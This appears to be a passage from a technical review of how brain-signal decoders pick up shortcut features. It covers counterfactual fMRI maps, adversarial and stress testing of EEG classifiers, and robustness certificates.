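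*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tested 63 familiar EEG features in three models and five clinical tasks by removing each feature from the model's internal summary. Performance reliably fell in 69% of the 945 combinations of feature, model and task. A simple classifier trained on the features whose removal lowered performance recovered, on average, 79% of the models' advantage over random features. The models therefore seem to rely largely on known patterns. But a familiar feature can still be a shortcut, since the strength of a rhythm can also reflect muscle tension or a person's identity.

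### Splitting by participant, session and site

A participant-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. This tests whether a decoder works on new people and prevents it from scoring well by recognising someone from training. The split doesn't remove differences between the groups, such as age.

A session-wise split tests the decoder on a recording session left out of training, which shows whether it relies on details such as the position of the cap that day. In Ravishankar and colleagues' handwriting data, one participant's accuracy was 45% when training included other trials from the test session, and between 33% and 43% when it didn't. For imagined handwriting, the decoder did no better than chance on any new session. Accuracy may have dropped because the decoder had used a shortcut, or because the brain signal itself changed between sessions.

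Some decoders work well on a different recording session from the one used to choose all their settings. Zhou and Roy (2026) tested this on the BCI Competition IV-2a data in *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*. ShallowCNN identified 70% of the imagined movements in the new session, compared with 48% for the best foundation model.

A site-wise split trains a decoder on data from some hospitals and tests it on data from another. This can reveal that the decoder relies on local equipment, data preparation or patient mix. Each training site needs examples of every class, because otherwise the decoder can learn to recognize the site instead of the diagnosis. Poor accuracy at the new site doesn't identify the cause, since the equipment and the patients usually change together.

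None of these splits can expose a shortcut that is present everywhere. Healthy people at every site move their lips when they speak, and an experiment that always runs its conditions in the same order may produce similar drift in every session. Randomising the order of trials addresses the timing problem. For muscle activity, Adeika and Osuagwu recommend reporting the decoder's accuracy with the artefact channels alone, with the 8–30 Hz rhythms alone, and at progressively higher frequencies. If accuracy keeps rising at frequencies above 30 Hz, they advise treating this as a sign of muscle activity until other evidence rules it out.

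## Finding exploited features with counterfactual brain maps

Decoding from the lip electrodes alone can expose a muscle artefact, but only if a researcher already suspects one, and nobody can list in advance every faint pattern a network might use. Other methods start from the trained decoder and try to show whatever it responds to. Many of them use fMRI, because a neuroscientist can compare the resulting images with what is known about each brain region.

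### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map shows how strongly a small change to each entry of the input would alter the decoder's output. The basic version is the gradient

∇ₓ p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the decoder gives to class y for the activity map x. An FGSM attacker computes almost the same table. The usual loss is L = −log p(y | x), so its gradient is the saliency map divided by −p(y | x). The researcher plots the table over a brain, while the attacker uses its signs to alter the input.

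A highlighted region need not have caused the decision, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in activity. Suppose a linear decoder multiplies the activity in region A by 5 and the activity in region B by 1. If A has an activity of 0 and B has an activity of 3, the whole score comes from B, but the saliency map highlights A. A region can also have a large weight only because it helps to cancel noise. And when a network is very confident, small changes hardly affect the probability, so the map can be blank even in the region that determined the decision. McClure and colleagues reduced this last problem by rescaling each model's scores so that its confidence better matched its accuracy.

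Multiplying the gradient by the input would correctly give the silent region a value of zero, but the resulting map can show little more than the input itself. McClure and colleagues cite research in which several popular methods, including this one, produced similar maps from a trained network and from one with random parameters. Such a map can't reveal what the network learned. Plain gradients have a different weakness, since a tiny amount of noise in the input can change the map dramatically.

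These problems matter because the methods are widely used. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 studies that applied explanation methods to brain imaging. They report that researchers often choose a method without considering its weaknesses.

### Maps from adversarially trained decoders

McClure and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs, leads to better saliency maps. If small input changes no longer alter the output much, the gradient should also be less erratic.

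Scoring a saliency map requires knowing what it should show, so the first tests used artificial "brains" of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into three classes. Some patches of activity appeared in only one class, some in two and some in all three. A patch that appears in every class is active but doesn't help distinguish the classes, so a good map should not highlight it.

They used two scores, both correlations. One compares the saliency map for the correct class with the difference between that class's pattern and the average of all the patterns. The other compares the saliency map for a different class with the change that would turn one class's pattern into the other's.

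Every model classified the artificial images perfectly, but the quality of their saliency maps varied widely. When the patches stayed in the same place, a simple classifier that compares each image with the class averages did best on the first score. When the patches shifted by up to a pixel from one artificial participant to the next, networks with adversarial training did better. Similarly, the same function can occupy slightly different places in different people's brains.

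The results on the Human Connectome Project maps were clearer. The ordinary network was 98.4% accurate and the adversarially trained one 98.1%, not a significant difference, but the saliency maps from the adversarially trained network scored significantly higher than those from every other method on both measures. A linear network with adversarial training was the most accurate model, at 99.2%, but its maps were worse, so accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a saliency map.

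McClure and colleagues asked what would turn a language map into a movement map. Multiplying the gradient by the input produced a misleading map, which removed the language activity but added none around the central sulcus, where the brain's main movement area lies.

These scores don't directly measure whether a saliency map is faithful to the decoder. For real scans, McClure and colleagues estimated the right answer from each person's activity maps, so a high score means the saliency map shows where activity differs between tasks. If a decoder relied on a faint shortcut, a faithful map would show the shortcut and score badly. Adversarial training may have raised the scores by changing which features the network used. That would improve the network, but the new map would not explain the old network's decisions. McClure and colleagues also didn't report accuracy under attack, so we can't tell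 from their study how closely map quality follows robustness.

### Counterfactuals and attacks

A counterfactual brain map is a synthetic activity map, made by altering a real one so that the decoder assigns it to a different class. Subtracting the real map from the synthetic one shows where more or less activity would have changed the decoder's classification. Unlike with a saliency map, a researcher can run the synthetic map through the decoder to check that the change has the claimed effect.

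Counterfactual maps and adversarial examples are defined very similarly. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which common methods for producing them coincide. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how far the altered input may be from the original.

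A person can look at an altered photograph of a panda and see whether it now shows a gibbon or the change has only fooled the network. If it does show a gibbon, the change is a useful explanation of what the network looks for. People can't check brain maps or EEG traces by eye in this way, so a method for altering brain maps has to enforce realism in some other way.

### How the generator works

Matsui and colleagues built the first counterfactual method for fMRI decoders that distinguish several tasks. Their decoder was VGG16, an object-recognition network already trained on photographs. They retrained it on 4,730 flattened activity maps from seven tasks, and it correctly classified 478 of 518 other maps.

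A second network, the generator, takes an activity map and a target task and outputs an altered map. It learns alongside a discriminator, a network that tries to tell real maps from generated ones and to identify the task. Write G(x, c) for the map that the generator produces from x for target task c. Training lowers the sum

L = L_real + L_class + 10 L_rec + L_dec.

- L_real measures realism. It is low when the discriminator scores generated maps as highly as real ones.
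- L_class is low when the discriminator assigns the altered map to the target task.
- L_rec measures reconstruction. It is the average of ‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁, the summed absolute difference between the original map and the result of converting it to the target task and then back to its own task c′.
- L_dec is low when the decoder under study assigns the altered map to the target task.

Matsui and colleagues took the first three terms from StarGAN, an existing network for altering photographs, and added the fourth. On its own, L_dec would train the generator to carry out a targeted attack. An ordinary attacker adjusts one recording at a time, whereas this training adjusts the generator until it can alter any map in a single pass. The realism and class terms are meant to keep the alterations close to real brain activity.

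None of the four loss terms directly limits the size of the change. The reconstruction term forces the generator to preserve enough information to recover the original map, but a large change can preserve that information too. Matsui and colleagues describe the alterations as minimal, but the loss does not guarantee that training will make them so.

### Success against controls

The generator altered all 518 test maps toward each task in turn. For six tasks, the decoder classified every altered map as the target task, and for the movement task it did so for 512 maps. This mostly confirms that the generator's training worked, because the generator was trained against the same decoder.

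Matsui and colleagues then tested how much of each alteration was necessary. They took the difference between the altered and original maps, set the lowest-ranked pixels to zero, and added the rest to the original. The target was a randomly chosen wrong task for the 478 maps that the decoder had classified correctly, and the correct task for the 40 it had misclassified.

| Part of the alteration removed | Correct maps moved to a wrong task (of 478) | Misclassified maps corrected (of 40) |
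|---|---|---|
| None | 476 (99.6%) | 40 (100%) |
| Lowest 20% of pixels | 470 (98%) | 40 (100%) |
| Lowest 40% | 327 (68%) | 39 (98%) |
| Lowest 60% | 125 (26%) | 38 (95%) |
| Lowest 80% | 9 (2%) | 24 (60%) |
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Control: difference between task averages | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (5%) |

The article's text gives a correction rate of 80% for the misclassified maps with the lowest 80% of pixels removed, but its table lists 24 of 40, which is 60%. The table also gives the control's 2 of 40 as 0.5% instead of 5%. Neither error changes the main pattern, that a fifth of the altered pixels was enough to correct most misclassifications but almost never enough to cause one. The misclassified maps evidently had small decision margins.

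For the control, Matsui and colleagues added the difference between two tasks' average maps to the original map. They tried strengths from 0 to 5 times the normal difference and kept whichever worked best. The control's success rate of under 1% is surprisingly low. At five times its normal strength, the difference should dominate the map, and a decoder that had learned each task's typical pattern should change its answer accordingly. Either this decoder relied heavily on something the averages don't capture, or the control did not work as intended.

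Beating this control also doesn't show that the alterations are meaningful. An ordinary targeted attack would probably beat it too, because the attack uses the decoder's gradient and the control does not. Comparing the alterations with PGD perturbations of the same size would have been more informative.

### Reading a counterfactual map

Matsui and colleagues asked why the decoder labelled movement maps "movement" rather than "emotion". On average, the two tasks differed most in the occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the head. The counterfactual maps also added activity in the side of the temporal lobe and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Earlier research links both to emotion.

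This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the decoder used those areas. The discriminator also rewards the generator for making a map look like a typical emotion map, so the generator might add orbitofrontal activity even if the decoder didn't use it. Restoring the original activity in that area alone and running the decoder again would show whether the decoder used it for that map.

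The most useful example is an emotion map that the decoder had mislabelled "social". The generator altered the map until the decoder labelled it "emotion", and the main change was added activity in the occipital cortex. This area handles basic visual information, so Matsui and colleagues concluded that the decoder had learned a bias in the dataset. The emotion task showed people pictures of faces and shapes, and the decoder apparently treated a strong visual response as a sign of emotion. Subtracting the misclassified map from the average emotion map gave a noisier picture, in which the occipital peak was hard to make out.

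A visual response is a good clue if the decoder only has to identify which of these seven tasks a person was doing. It becomes a shortcut feature if someone uses the decoder to study emotion or applies it to people who hear emotional stories instead of seeing faces. However, the evidence comes from a single map, and Matsui and colleagues did not test the decoder on an emotion task without pictures.

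### Exaggerating a faint feature

A single alteration may include a pattern too faint to see. Counterfactual exaggeration repeats the alteration to make the pattern stronger. Researchers had already used this method on medical images to find a previously unknown sign of diabetic macular edema, a disease of the retina.

Matsui and colleagues applied it to brain maps as follows:

1. Take a real map, such as one from the emotion task, and run it through the generator with "emotion" as the target.
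2. Run the output through the generator again with the same target, up to eight times in all.
3. Subtract the third map from the eighth. Most of the person's own activity is in both maps and cancels out, leaving whatever grew between the third pass and the eighth.
4. Add this difference to other real maps and see how the decoder classifies them.

In some cases, the difference was a fine, regular texture that looked nothing like brain activity. It was hard to see in the original map but became obvious after repeated passes. Matsui and colleagues extracted 12 such patterns from randomly chosen maps and added each one to all 518 test maps. The altered maps looked only slightly different from the originals, but the decoder assigned an average of 55.0% of them to the pattern's target task, compared with about 14% (one in seven) expected by chance.

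About a seventh of the test maps already came from the target task. If the decoder still assigned all of those to that task, then on average the patterns switched just under half of the others to it. The patterns varied widely in effectiveness, with a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points, and with only 12 of them the average is a rough estimate.

### Does the texture reveal adversarial vulnerability?

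Matsui and colleagues think the textures probably reflect the decoder's adversarial vulnerability, and they point to the texture bias of image networks. The textures strongly resemble an attack because each is a fixed pattern that pushes many different maps toward one chosen class, much like the universal perturbations that Liu and colleagues made for EEG.

But Matsui and colleagues did not run a standard adversarial test. They set no perturbation budget and describe the textures only as relatively small, so readers can't compare their size with that of perturbations in other studies. They also report no control using a random pattern of equal strength, which matters because random noise alone did much of the damage in some of the EEG experiments. They didn't test any defence either, so it's unknown whether adversarial training or simple smoothing would have made the textures harmless.

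The maps' low resolution is another limit. Shrinking them from their original 570 by 1,320 pixels made the generator easier to train but left less than 1% of the pixels. A texture that is fine on the small map would be coarse on the full one, and a decoder trained at full resolution might not respond to it. A further limit is that all the maps came from the Human Connectome Project, where every participant did the same tasks under the same procedures.

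The result shows that faint, fixed patterns can change this decoder's answer on many maps. It is weaker evidence that the decoder relies on such patterns in unaltered maps.

### Could the generator have made the texture?

A texture that appears after eight passes through a generator could come from the generator itself, since reconstruction losses are known to encourage hidden patterns. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a pair of networks to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details that the street maps didn't appear to contain. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

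The map contained the dots as a faint, high-frequency signal, which became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG. The reconstruction loss had trained one network to encode the information in this faint signal and the other to decode it. Chu and colleagues compare this with an adversarial attack, because a tiny change to the second network's input produces a large, chosen change in its output.

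Matsui and colleagues used the same kind of reconstruction loss and gave it ten times the weight of the other terms. When their generator turns a movement map into an emotion map, it has to keep enough information to restore the original later, and it could store that information in a faint texture. The pressure to hide information may be weaker than in the street-map case, since two activity maps contain similar amounts of detail, while a photograph contains far more than a street map. Repeated passes could also amplify any other regular error in the generator's output.

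The decoder term might explain why the decoder responds to the texture, which a hidden code for reconstruction would not explain by itself. This term rewards the generator for any pattern that pushes the decoder toward the target task, whether or not real maps contain it. Early training may also have contributed. The decoder first learned to recognise objects in photographs, where textures are useful clues, and it may have kept some sensitivity to texture after retraining on brain maps.

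If real emotion maps contain a weak form of the texture, the decoder has learned a feature of the data, and removing the texture from real maps should lower its accuracy. If only generated maps contain it, an attacker could use the texture to fool the decoder, but it plays no part in the decoder's ordinary decisions. Matsui and colleagues did not look for the texture in unaltered maps, but they think it is unlikely to reflect biologically important activity.

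They also trained five copies of the decoder but do not report whether a texture made with one copy affects the others. If it did, the effect would probably not be due to a quirk of a single network.

### A direct comparison with a newer method

*DreaMR* (Bedel and Çukur, 2023) replaced the generator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from scans. The method adds noise to a real scan and then removes it in stages, using the decoder's gradient at the end of each stage to nudge the scan toward the target class. The diffusion model was trained on real scans without class labels, so it should pull the result back toward realistic brain activity after most of the nudges.

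Bedel and Çukur compared their method with Matsui and colleagues' method, which they retrained on their own data. Their inputs were the activity of brain regions over time rather than flattened maps, and they used a different decoder. In one test of whether the counterfactual scans contained real signs of the target class, they trained a simple classifier on those scans and tested it on real ones.

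| Measure | DreaMR | Matsui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features changed, seven tasks (lower is better) | 16.3 | 37.5 |
| Accuracy on real scans, seven tasks | 85.8% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy on real scans, sex from resting activity | 74.0% | 49.1% |
| Time per counterfactual, seven tasks | 1.17 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The 58.3% is well above chance for seven tasks, so the older method's counterfactuals contained real information about the tasks. They appear to have contained no information about sex that the simple classifier could use. The generator was trained to change the decoder's output, and it may have done so partly with patterns that are uncommon in real scans. These results support the suspicion about the textures, although Bedel and Çukur did not examine textures or repeat the exaggeration experiment.

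### Connectomes and diagnosis

Later fMRI work has mostly moved from classifying tasks to classifying diagnoses, using functional connectomes (tables of correlations between brain regions) as input. Realistic counterfactuals are harder to make for these tables because each one must be symmetric and resemble a brain network as a whole. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) describes a generator that uses an atlas of brain regions to handle these constraints.

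*GCAN* (2024) also uses counterfactuals to train a new diagnostic model. It finds the connections that change most when a generator converts healthy connectomes into those of people with cognitive decline, or the reverse, and gives those connections more weight in the new model. This might make the model more accurate, but it could also make it rely more on a shortcut. For example, if the patients moved more in the scanner than the healthy volunteers, the counterfactuals could highlight the effects of movement, and the new model would give those effects more weight.

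Counterfactuals for patients can also be overinterpreted. *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis* generates several altered connectomes for each person with schizophrenia, and a language model then turns the changes into plain-language recommendations. But a change that switches a classifier's output to "healthy" is not evidence that the same change in the brain would make the patient better.

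*Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, which deals with brain anatomy, notes that different alterations can reverse the same decision for one person and may have little in common. A single counterfactual can therefore reveal one feature that the decoder responds to and miss another.

### Counterfactuals and prototypes for EEG

With EEG, a generated recording is harder to judge by eye. *COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations* (Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings instead. To explain a seizure detector's decision, the method searches earlier recordings for one that received the opposite answer but is otherwise similar. Because this counterfactual is real, it can't contain a generator's artefacts. But two real recordings differ in many ways at once, so the method seems less suited to isolating a faint feature.

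*New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025) found an unexpected feature using an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal code to the exact recording that would produce it. The network distinguished normal from abnormal clinical EEG with 85.5% accuracy. Running it backwards from the centre of each class produced a typical "healthy" and a typical "pathological" recording. These recordings are class prototypes rather than counterfactuals, because they don't start from any one person's recording.

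The prototypes showed some well-known differences, such as slow waves over the temporal lobes in abnormal EEG. They also differed at the front of the head in activity below 0.5 cycles per second, which earlier visualisations had not highlighted. The researchers then removed everything above that frequency from the real recordings and retrained the network. The network still reached 75.4% accuracy, as did a much simpler statistical model that used only three numbers per electrode.

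Measurements of the original recordings confirmed that this slow frontal activity was stronger in the healthy group, possibly because patients moved their eyes less. If so, the feature might reflect a real effect of illness on eye control, but it would not be a direct sign of abnormal brain activity.

No one has done a comparable check on the texture in Matsui and colleagues' maps. In the EEG study, the generated signals only suggested a feature, and real recordings provided the evidence that it predicts the diagnosis. The new networks and the simple model show that the information is in the data, but not how heavily the original network relied on it. Measuring that would require removing the slow activity from the test recordings and seeing how far the original network's accuracy fell.

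## Testing a decoder before it is deployed

Counterfactual maps and shortcut audits can show which features a decoder uses, but not how often it will fail when something alters its input. Testers can estimate this in three ways. In an attack test, they search for the most damaging change within a set limit. In a stress test, they apply faults that could happen in ordinary use, such as a loose electrode. The third way is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit can alter the decoder's output.

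A decoder's worst-case accuracy is the share of trials it classifies correctly under the best possible attack within a budget. Nobody can normally compute this exactly, because there are too many possible changes to try. An attack test gives an upper limit, so if PGD lowers accuracy to 30%, worst-case accuracy is at most 30%, and a better attack might lower accuracy further. A certificate gives a lower limit. If it covers 10% of trials, all classified correctly, worst-case accuracy is at least 10%. A stress test only measures accuracy under the faults the tester chose.

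Worst-case accuracy matters even if nobody attacks the decoder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it. Such a failure could still occur in ordinary use, because 10,000 people using a decoder that makes one decision a second for eight hours a day would reach a billion decisions within four days.

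### Steps, restarts and transfer

An attack can fail because the tester ran it badly, which makes the decoder look more robust than it is. Taking too few steps is a common mistake. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) presents software for testing seizure detectors, with a demonstration that lists PGD budgets up to 1.0. But the attack took ten steps of 0.01, so no entry could move more than 0.1 from its starting point, and the results for the larger budgets probably understate the possible damage. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often.

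PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a more damaging change exists elsewhere within the budget. Restarting from other random points reduces this risk. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which at least ten starting points were effective.

A transfer check attacks the decoder with perturbations made on a similar model. An attacker with full access to the decoder should do at least as well as one without it, so if transferred perturbations do more damage than direct ones, the direct attack is faulty. If the decoder is built on a public encoder, testers can make these perturbations on that encoder, as Cong and colleagues showed. Testers can also run a gradient-free attack, which uses only the decoder's outputs.

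If the decoder has a defence, the tester has to assume that the attacker knows about it and will adapt. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to design adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences. The researchers read each paper and its code, looked for reasons the defence might fail, and designed an attack based on them. They concluded that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test to support it, not that the ideas underlying the defences were worthless.

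### Useless gradients

If a developer rounds every EEG reading to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network, a tiny change to a reading usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent (PGD) fails because it has no gradient to follow. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient may still find a perturbation that works.

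In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified this problem and two related ones. A defence that randomly alters its input gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages the gradient over many alterations. A defence that passes the input through a very long chain of calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode, but the attacker can restate the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

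Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

These signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although researchers soon began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this for defences that add random noise inside the network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

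### An attack test of compressed decoders

Portable devices often use compressed networks, which need less memory and computation. Rehman and Shafique tested whether compression also protects against adversarial attacks. The table gives the average accuracy of the full and compressed networks across nine people. Guessing would give 25%.

| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.005 |
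|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | 30% of weights removed | 57.5% | 23.1% |
| EEGNet | 50% of weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet | 70% of weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, with further training | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| ShallowCNN | Full | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowCNN | 50% of weights removed | 57.5% | 42.1% |
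| ShallowCNN | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.6% | 42.1% |

No version that kept its clean accuracy was noticeably more robust. The version with 70% of its weights removed lost only two points of accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was already very low. Reporting only the drop in accuracy would make it look like the best of the group.

The 8-bit networks round their internal numbers, which could easily have produced a false result. Rehman and Shafique avoided this by attacking a simulation in which the rounding steps had usable gradients. They also tried perturbations made on the full EEGNet, which reduced the converted 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.8%. The direct attack was slightly stronger, as expected, reducing accuracy to 22.6%.

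They then ran the 8-bit networks from one of the three training runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. EEGNet's accuracy on the device was 59.0% without an attack and 27.8% with one, compared with 59.2% and 27.6% in the simulation. The device's predictions matched the simulation's on 97% to 98% of trials for EEGNet and about 95% for ShallowCNN. The 8-bit EEGNet took twice as long per trial on the device as the full-precision version, because part of it still ran at full precision and the device had to convert between formats.

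The testing left gaps because it used only gradient-based attacks and five random starts rather than ten. More steps made no difference in a pilot, but the attacked EEGNet scored 37.4% there, so the pilot data was evidently easier for the decoder than the full test. A stronger attack would be unlikely to change the conclusion about EEGNet, which was already below chance. It might matter more for ShallowCNN, whose apparent advantage depends on how well the attack worked.

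### Robustness claimed from FGSM alone

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* reports far better results for a small new network that classifies spectrogram images of EEG. The article describes FGSM and PGD but gives results only for FGSM. The network's accuracy was 88.2% on clean images. Under FGSM attack, it was 100.00% at ε = 0.1, 99.99% at 0.3 and 99.94% at 0.5.

These numbers can't represent worst-case accuracy. The image values were scaled to between 0 and 1, so with ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A decoder must give identical images the same answer, so with four equally common classes it can be right only 25% of the time. Carlini and colleagues had made this argument about photographs seven years earlier.

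It's also strange that accuracy rose under attack. EEGNet went from 42.4% on clean images to 50.8% at ε = 0.1, and DeepConvNet went from 47.7% to 99.4%. A separate column in the same table lists accuracy "after attack", with no stated budget, as 73.0% for the new network and 5.3% for EEGNet.

One possible explanation is that the networks had trained on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to choose the sign of each change, so a network trained on these images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This explanation is uncertain, because a figure caption mentions a "robust model" but the article lists adversarial training as future work. The article credits the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging over ten networks. The averaging is also a problem unless there was a separate test set. Each network trained on nine-tenths of the data, with a different tenth held out,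 so most of the ten would already have trained on any given test image.

| Check | Rehman and Shafique | *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step attack at least as strong as one-step | Yes, by up to 0.9 points | No many-step results |
| More steps make no difference | Yes, in a pilot | Not reported |
| Accuracy falls to chance at a large budget | EEGNet does by ε = 0.005 | 99.94% at ε = 0.5 |
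| Transferred attack no stronger than direct attack | Yes | Not reported |
| Gradient-free attack | Not reported | Not reported |

Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack, since its inventors proposed it to show how linearly neural networks behave, not to measure robustness. FGSM worked almost as well as PGD on EEGNet, but a tester has to run both to find this out.

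### Stress tests with ordinary faults

Bindra tested EEGNet on noise, silent channels, changes in amplitude and shifts in time, using recordings of the same nine people imagining movements. Without these faults, its accuracy was 59.4%. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with each fault.

| Fault | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at all frequencies | 2.7 | 16.2 | 30.9 |
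| Noise in the alpha band | – | 13.8 | 28.2 |
| Noise in the high-beta band | – | 25.5 | 31.9 |
| Noise in the low-gamma band | – | 16.2 | 30.1 |
| Silent channels | 15.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

The drop in accuracy understates how unstable the decoder became. With the mildest channel loss, accuracy fell by only 16 points, but the decoder changed its answer on 42% of trials. Many of these changes must have replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer or with the right one, but a user would still notice that the device had become erratic.

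Halving the amplitude lowered performance by 29.6 points, and raising it by half lowered performance by 12.3. Shifting the trial by 32 samples, about an eighth of a second, lowered it by only 1.7. The amplitude results probably exaggerate the danger, because Bindra applied the faults after standardising each trial. If an amplifier halved the whole signal before that step, dividing by the standard deviation would restore it.

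Bindra compares the damage from these faults with a PGD attack at ε = 0.25, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. But the perturbations differ greatly in size. If the noise strength is a standard deviation and each trial has about 24,750 numbers, noise of strength 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 79. That is over 300 times the attack's budget, assuming the budget is also Euclidean. Similar losses of accuracy therefore don't mean that the decoder is equally sensitive to noise and attacks.

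### No single ranking of models

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on six EEG foundation models and EEGNet, using ten datasets. They trained every model on clean data and added faults only during testing. BIOT learned almost nothing on most tasks, so they left it out of the later comparisons. The other models' average balanced accuracy on clean recordings ranged from 64.7% (EEGNet) to 70.7% (NeuroRVQ).

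BrainOmni was the most robust to noise, losing 6.3 points when the noise had about three times the power of the recording, while the other models lost between 11.9 and 20.1. But when Širca and colleagues set each channel to zero with a probability of one half, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points, and REVE lost the least, 6.8. These are averages over eight datasets, and the largest loss on a single dataset was 35.1 points.

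Much of BrainOmni's weakness came from the way the test represented a missing channel. When Širca and colleagues removed the channels from the input instead of filling them with zeros, BrainOmni's loss shrank from 12.8 points to 2.4, and NeuroRVQ's from 11.9 to 4.8. A flat line of zeros is an unusual signal that seems to mislead these models, while removing the channels mostly doesn't. A device that can detect a dead electrode and drop its channel might therefore do much better than one that sends zeros. Some models can't accept a variable number of channels, so no version of this test is fair to all of them.

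Širca and colleagues also silenced the signals from particular parts of the head. Silencing the region that should carry the relevant signal usually harmed the models more than silencing a control region. In two movement datasets, however, silencing the control region did more harm to most models, which the researchers attribute to eye movements. A stress test can therefore also reveal that a decoder relies on a shortcut feature.

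Neither study included realistic muscle artefacts or electrodes that had moved. Good results on these tests are evidence about the faults tested, but only weak evidence about others.

### Missed seizures and false alarms

A doctor needs to know how many seizures a detector misses and how many false alarms it raises each day. Mohammadi and Zarei measure both. They demonstrated their software on SeizureTransformer, a recent detector, with recordings from Temple University Hospital. Without any added fault, SeizureTransformer detected 57% of seizures and raised 16.7 false alarms a day.

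Noise as strong as the recording cut seizure detection to 36% and false alarms to 1.5 a day. A nurse might take the fewer alarms as a good sign. Mains hum of similar strength did little harm, and the decoder detected 59% of seizures and raised 12.8 false alarms a day.

Under one PGD attack, the detector caught 98% to 100% of seizures but raised 247 to 286 false alarms a day, or about one every five or six minutes. The other attack lowered detection to between 39% and 49%. The labels for the two attacks appear to be swapped in the results table, which lists the first as the attack meant to suppress seizure reports and the second as the one meant to produce more alarms.

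Other results also suggest errors in the test. Silencing two electrodes at the back of the head, or two at the sides, made the detector miss every seizure. A processing failure seems more likely than a real weakness, because the software already fills missing electrodes with zeros in ordinary recordings from this hospital. In a smaller run on ten people, the detector also responded to seizures about as strongly with channels silenced as without.

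Four different filters left every score in the full test identical to the baseline, even though one of them removed everything above 25 cycles per second. The filters clearly changed the detector's responses in the smaller run, so they may never have taken effect in the full test. A stress test should include a check that the fault reached the decoder.

### What a certificate proves

Bindra's certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a decoder's scores can change. Write m(x) for the list of class scores that the decoder gives to trial x. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the decoder if, for every pair of possible inputs,

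‖m(x₁) − m(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

If an attacker changes the trial by at most ε, the list of scores therefore moves by at most Lε. Even a small movement can still change the decoder's answer if the two highest scores are nearly equal.

What matters is the decision margin, the true class's lead over its closest rival. An attacker does best by lowering the true class's score and raising the rival's equally. If each moves by a, the list of scores moves by √2·a in Euclidean length, while the margin shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. The decoder's answer is therefore safe whenever

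margin > √2 Lε.

Suppose L is 10 and ε is 0.05. The scores can then move by at most 0.5, and the margin can shrink by at most about 0.71, so a trial with a margin of 1 is safe. At a margin of 0.4, safety isn't guaranteed, though every attack may still fail.

It is hard to find a small enough L. Bindra calculated the most that each layer could stretch a change in its input and multiplied the results. If each of five layers can at most double a change, this gives an L of 32. The true value is usually much lower, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

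### A bound that holds while the decoder fails

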